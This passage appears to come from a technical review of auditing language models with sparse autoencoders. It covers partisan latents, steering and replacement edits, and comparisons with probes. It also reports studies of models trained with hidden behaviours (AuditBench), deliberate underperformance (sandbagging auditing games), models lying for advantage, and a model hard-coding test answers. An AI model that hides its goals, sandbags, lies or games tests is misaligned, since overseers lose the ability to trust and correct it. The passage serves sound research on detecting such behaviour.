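Of the ten latents with the largest weights in that probe, five had recognisable political content. Latent 9036 was most active on attacks on the administration over taxes, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy, and its top thirty tweets were all Republican. Latent 19268 was most active on tweets about voting rights and democracy, and its top thirty were all Democratic. Another latent in the top ten responded to heated rhetoric from both parties. The five political latents represent talking points, each combining a party with a few subjects. Their top tweets show that a latent is specific to one party, but they do not show how many of that party's tweets do not activate it.

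Tam steered the model along the probe's direction on 150 prompts, but this did not consistently switch it between support and opposition. For "Medicare for All would", pushing left produced praise and pushing right produced an attack. For "Repealing Obamacare would", the model argued against repeal in both cases. Pushing left on a prompt about packing the Supreme Court produced criticism of the idea, attributed to Barack Obama. Removing the direction did not reliably make the model neutral either, as it still argued against Medicare for All.

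A two-party axis is a poor guide to neutrality because every tweet in the data has one of two labels. A score near the middle could mean a neutral attitude, a mixed one, uncertainty, or no political content. Tam gives Rand Paul's yearly "Happy Festivus" as an example of a tweet without a partisan signal. A third stance might also lie off the axis, like the third corner of a triangle, where a two-party probe would not detect it. A direct test would need passages labelled as supporting, opposing or neutral towards the same proposal, as well as passages unrelated to it.

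#### Silent latents and a large constant

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) applied the dictionary to the Instruct model and the base model from which Meta made it, using 84 short prompts such as "Abortion access in America should be". The five political latents were active on a few prompts in the base model but on none in the Instruct model. Steering along the partisan direction still changes the Instruct model's output, however. Tam concludes that the training that made the model balanced left its partisan structure intact but disconnected it from the output.

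The silence could also arise because Tam trained the dictionary on tweets and then applied it to prompts. Adding a latent's direction shifted the partisan score equally in both models, but the arithmetic guarantees this for any two models, so it is not evidence that the structure survived.

The decoder bias, which a list of active latents leaves out, supplied 0.114 of the Instruct model's average partisan score of 0.169, or 68%. All the latents together supplied 0.041. Tam attributes the bias to the average congressional tweet. However, the average score is $-0.086$ for Democratic tweets and $0.080$ for Republican ones, so the average for all tweets must lie between the two. If these figures use the same scale as the bias's 0.114, that value is too high for the bias to be the average tweet.

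Most of the latents' net contribution came from latent 32143, which tracks numbered lists and formal citations. The tweets that activated it most were largely Republican, so the model's tendency to write structured answers raised its score on the party axis.

### Replacing one value with another

Researchers who have labels can build a dictionary from the variables' values. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) does this for GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". Three categorical variables describe each sentence: the recipient's name (Mary), the repeated name (John), and which of the two comes first. The names come from a list of 216.

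Makelov and colleagues averaged activations over labelled sentences to estimate the centred vector $u$ of each value. To change a value, they add the new vector and subtract the old one:

$$a' = a + u_{\text{new}} - u_{\text{old}}.$$

They used these edits as the standard for judging SAEs. In the main test, they could change only two latents, by removing latents active on the original sentence or adding latents from a sentence with the new value. They then checked whether the model's prediction matched the one it makes when the whole activation comes from the altered sentence.

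A dictionary with about 93,000 latents, one for every combination of the three variables, could pass this test by overwriting the entire activation, so Makelov and colleagues also measured how much of the activation each edit removed. TopK SAEs with three active latents did about as well as the labelled dictionary when the researchers could choose the best latents for each edit. ReLU SAEs did much worse.

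Those SAEs were trained on sentences from the task itself. ReLU SAEs trained on general web text, which an auditor is more likely to have, did even worse. In a small model trained on children's stories, Makelov and colleagues tried TopK SAEs trained on general stories. Changing up to eight latents had less effect than the labelled edits.

#### A hidden variable and a split one

One attention head in GPT-2 represents and uses both the recipient's name and the repeated name. In the best of many SAEs, 85% of recipient names had a latent with an F1 score of at least 0.5, but no SAE had such latents for more than 10% of repeated names. The vectors for recipient names are slightly longer than those for repeated names. Shrinking them gave more repeated names latents, so the difference in length explains at least part of the gap. An auditor reading one of these dictionaries could easily conclude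 that the head ignores the repeated name.

In the same head, SAEs often split the order of the names, which has only two values, into ten or more latents. Each latent had no clear meaning and was active on a small, mostly separate set of sentences. Similar latents appeared with other random seeds and other training data, so overfitting does not fully explain them.

Makelov and colleagues reproduced the splitting with artificial data in which each of two values is a round cloud of points. A suitable random dictionary with many latents had a lower loss than a dictionary with one latent per cloud. The earlier result that a variable with $K$ values needs at most $K$ latents assumes that each value is a single point, which is rarely true in a model's activations.

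### Comparisons with probes and prompts

Auditors who have labels may not need an SAE. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on SAE latents with ordinary probes on activations in 113 yes-or-no tasks. The SAE probes did not do better, even when labels were scarce, unbalanced or partly wrong. Peng, Movva and colleagues describe a comparison by Wu and colleagues on 500 concepts, in which four simpler methods beat SAEs at detection, and both prompting and fine-tuning beat them at steering. Peng, Movva and colleagues note that later work has improved SAE steering by choosing latents more carefully.

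More recent results on deception are similar. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared SAE latents with raw activations at one layer of Gemma-2-27B. Probes mostly scored the same or slightly lower with the latents. The main exception was a setting involving pressure and harm, where some probes improved.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that the most useful latent for deciding whether a historical figure is male was active on references to women. A probe can use this latent because every figure in the task is either male or female, so inactivity indicates a male figure. But the latent would also be inactive on text that mentions nobody.

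Some of their other top latents had no apparent connection to the task. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) warns that searching thousands of latents will turn up many correlations by chance. If none of 32,768 latents were related to a property, a 5% significance test would still flag about 1,600 of them. The paper proposes knockoffs, artificial copies that preserve the correlations among latents but have no link of their own to the property. The method selects a latent only if its link to the property is clearly stronger than its copy's. This limits the share of false findings but doesn't merge fragments, since ten latents for one value can all be genuinely linked to it.

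#### Can benchmarks detect a better dictionary?

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested six measures from SAEBench, the standard set of SAE benchmarks. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) is the most relevant to rival values, because it uses several classes from one category, such as professions. It trains a probe for each class, then removes the latents that most affect one probe. A dictionary scores well if this damages that probe much more than the others.

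Chanin ran a version of TPP on artificial data with known features, using groups of four mutually exclusive siblings. At the standard setting, which removes ten latents, the scores had almost no correlation with how well the dictionaries matched the true features ($-0.03$). On Gemma, when the test removed 50 or more latents, scores fell as training went on.

Part of the problem may be that the categories are mutually exclusive. A probe for "doctor" can use a latent for "nurse" as evidence against "doctor", so removing that latent may damage both probes even in a perfect dictionary. Chanin doesn't test this explanation.

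Another benchmark, Spurious Correlation Removal, ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones. The most reliable measure was a form of sparse probing that used the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues, but it did not separate variants of the same design well, and it tests only one property at a time. A designer who improved how a dictionary represents rival values would therefore have no dependable benchmark for measuring the improvement.

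### Audits with sparse autoencoders

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), the latest large test, found no benefit from SAEs. It studied odd behaviour that arises naturally. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a function with parameters named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30.

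They then gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would alter the behaviour. With the SAE tool, Claude could also look up the 15 most active latents at chosen tokens, each with an automatic description. It did no better than with the transcript alone, and two other tools that describe activations in words did not help either. The tools sometimes supplied useful facts and sometimes misled Claude. This test concerns the causes of behaviour, so a dictionary could fail it and still identify the values a model represents.

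For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it would not readily disclose. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each version, using ordinary chat and at most one extra tool. The agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which generated many varied texts for the model to complete. SAEs gave little benefit overall.

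SAEs did help with one behaviour that is a stance, scepticism towards AI regulation. In one type of model, the agent identified it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The active latents concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. The agent then questioned the model about policy until the bias appeared. It thus got the subject from the SAE and found the value by questioning the model. This matches the discovery view of how SAEs should work, although two prompting tools found the same behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

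The agent can also fail to follow up on a useful latent. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. Its active latents included one for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

An audit may also fail because the model shows the behaviour only weakly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models, with an unmodified Qwen3-14B as the control. Only seven passed, by showing their behaviour on more than half of the trigger prompts and clearly more often than the control. The success rates above come from Llama versions that all showed their behaviour more than the original model did, so this result does not undermine them.

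Earlier exercises provide less evidence about SAEs. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team tried to identify models that deliberately underperform, but did not use SAEs because training one for each model would have taken too long. When the researchers examined latents afterwards, they found some for programming errors, hedging and refusal in two of the models. They remained divided over whether this would have helped and thought it could have raised false alarms. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention a 2025 exercise in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective, but that result does not show how much any one tool contributed.

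### Four possible errors

**Reading an inactive latent as absence of the feature.** Latents can be inactive when the feature is present. Gemma's latent for "starts with S" is inactive on "short", and this is still the best-documented case because both a labelled probe and an intervention confirmed that the letter was there. DeLeeuw, Sharma and Chawla (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, found something similar in a setting closer to an audit. Latents with the automatic label "deception" were rarely active while models lied to gain an advantage, and steering more than 100 such latents failed to stop the lying. They call these findings preliminary. The labels may also be wrong, since a latent that is active on stories about deception does not necessarily track the model's own deception. Tam's five inactive latents are weaker evidence because of the mismatch between tweets and prompts.

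An auditor could miss a categorical variable's default value if the SAE represents it in the decoder bias, but the case for this error is mostly theoretical. Toy experiments have shown the decoder bias taking over part of a feature, and Tam's decomposition shows that the bias can supply most of a score along a labelled direction. Neither result shows that a language-model SAE represents a categorical variable's usual value in its bias. Published audits are unlikely to settle the question, because an auditor who missed a value this way would have nothing to report.

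A dictionary can split one variable across many latents, as the ten or more latents for the order of two names show, but an auditor could avoid counting each latent as a separate finding. Three of Tam's political latents are Republican, and an auditor might list them as three biases, though Tam treats them as parts of one direction. Merging them could also be a mistake, because a latent for crime and inflation differs in content from one for attacks on the administration, and the model may use them differently.

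**Raising one value without lowering its rivals.** The problem follows from geometry. Suppose the vectors for "opposes" and "supports" have equal length, and the activation contains "opposes". After an auditor adds "supports" at full strength, the result is equally similar to both:

| Arrangement of the values | Result of adding "supports" to "opposes" |
|---|---|
| Two opposite directions | The two cancel |
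| Right angles | Both are present at full strength |
| Equilateral triangle | The negative of "neutral" |

Doubling the strength gives exactly "supports" in the first arrangement. In the triangle, it gives a vector that is $\sqrt3$ times as long as the real "supports" vector and has a component along the "neutral" direction that is three times as negative. Subtracting the old value while adding the new one gives the exact result in all three arrangements.

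It is unclear how often this spoils steering in practice. Makelov and colleagues replaced values, so their results don't show how often adding a new value without removing the old one would fail. Adding alone works in some cases. In OthelloGPT, pushing a square towards one value was enough to change the predicted moves, and in Tam's base model, adding a single latent's direction visibly changed the text.

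### Checks on a dictionary

**Labelled probes.** An auditor who suspects that a model tracks a writer's attitude can train a probe for each value, with "neutral" and "no attitude" as separate classes. Passages where the probe detects opposition but the "opposes" latent is inactive reveal gaps in the latent's coverage that a list of its top examples would not show. The labels also provide the value vectors needed for replacement edits. However, a probe can do badly if its categories differ from the model's. Linear probes for black and white discs did badly in OthelloGPT because the network represents discs as *mine* and *yours*.

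**Co-activation tables.** Labels make such a table much easier to interpret. Suppose an auditor has 100 passages of each kind and three candidate latents, no two of which are ever active together. The counts might look like this:

| Label | Latent A | Latent B | Latent C | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports | 96 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Opposes | 1 | 61 | 34 | 4 |
| Neutral | 1 | 0 | 2 | 97 |
| No attitude | 0 | 1 | 0 | 99 |

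In this invented example, latents B and C are fragments of "opposes". No latent is active for either "neutral" or "no attitude", so the auditor cannot use the latents to tell them apart. Without the labels, the auditor would see three mutually exclusive latents and might assume that each stood for one of the three values. The shared label is the only reason in the table to merge B and C. To find out whether the model treats them alike, the auditor would have to edit each one and compare the effects.

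**Dorrell's test on new data.** A dictionary that suits its training text may not suit the text under audit. Dorrell's condition for optimal codes can reveal some mismatches without labels. A pair of latents passes if one minus the cosine between their directions lies within the range of the second latent's relative activity, measured on the new text wherever the first latent is inactive. Nested latents with different directions fail. The GPT-2 dictionary that passed on OpenWebText also passed the pairwise test on English Wikipedia, but some pairs failed on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. Failures also became more common as Dorrell applied the dictionary to layers further from its own. In one failing pair, a latent that represents islands and beaches in ordinary text was active on nested indentation in code, so an auditor who trusted its label would have misread the code.

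A related test is to search the reconstruction error for missing features. If an error pattern appears only when a particular latent is active, an optimal dictionary would have added the pattern to that latent. The clearest failures were again in code.

A pass means little, because most pairs pass easily. Failures can result from a small sample, in which a latent that is active on a single token looks nested inside every other latent active on that token. Tam's 84 prompts would be far too few. An auditor should therefore also run the test on an equal amount of the original training text and look for failures that appear only in the new text. Another limitation is that Dorrell derived the condition for L1 dictionaries, whereas Tam's is a TopK dictionary.
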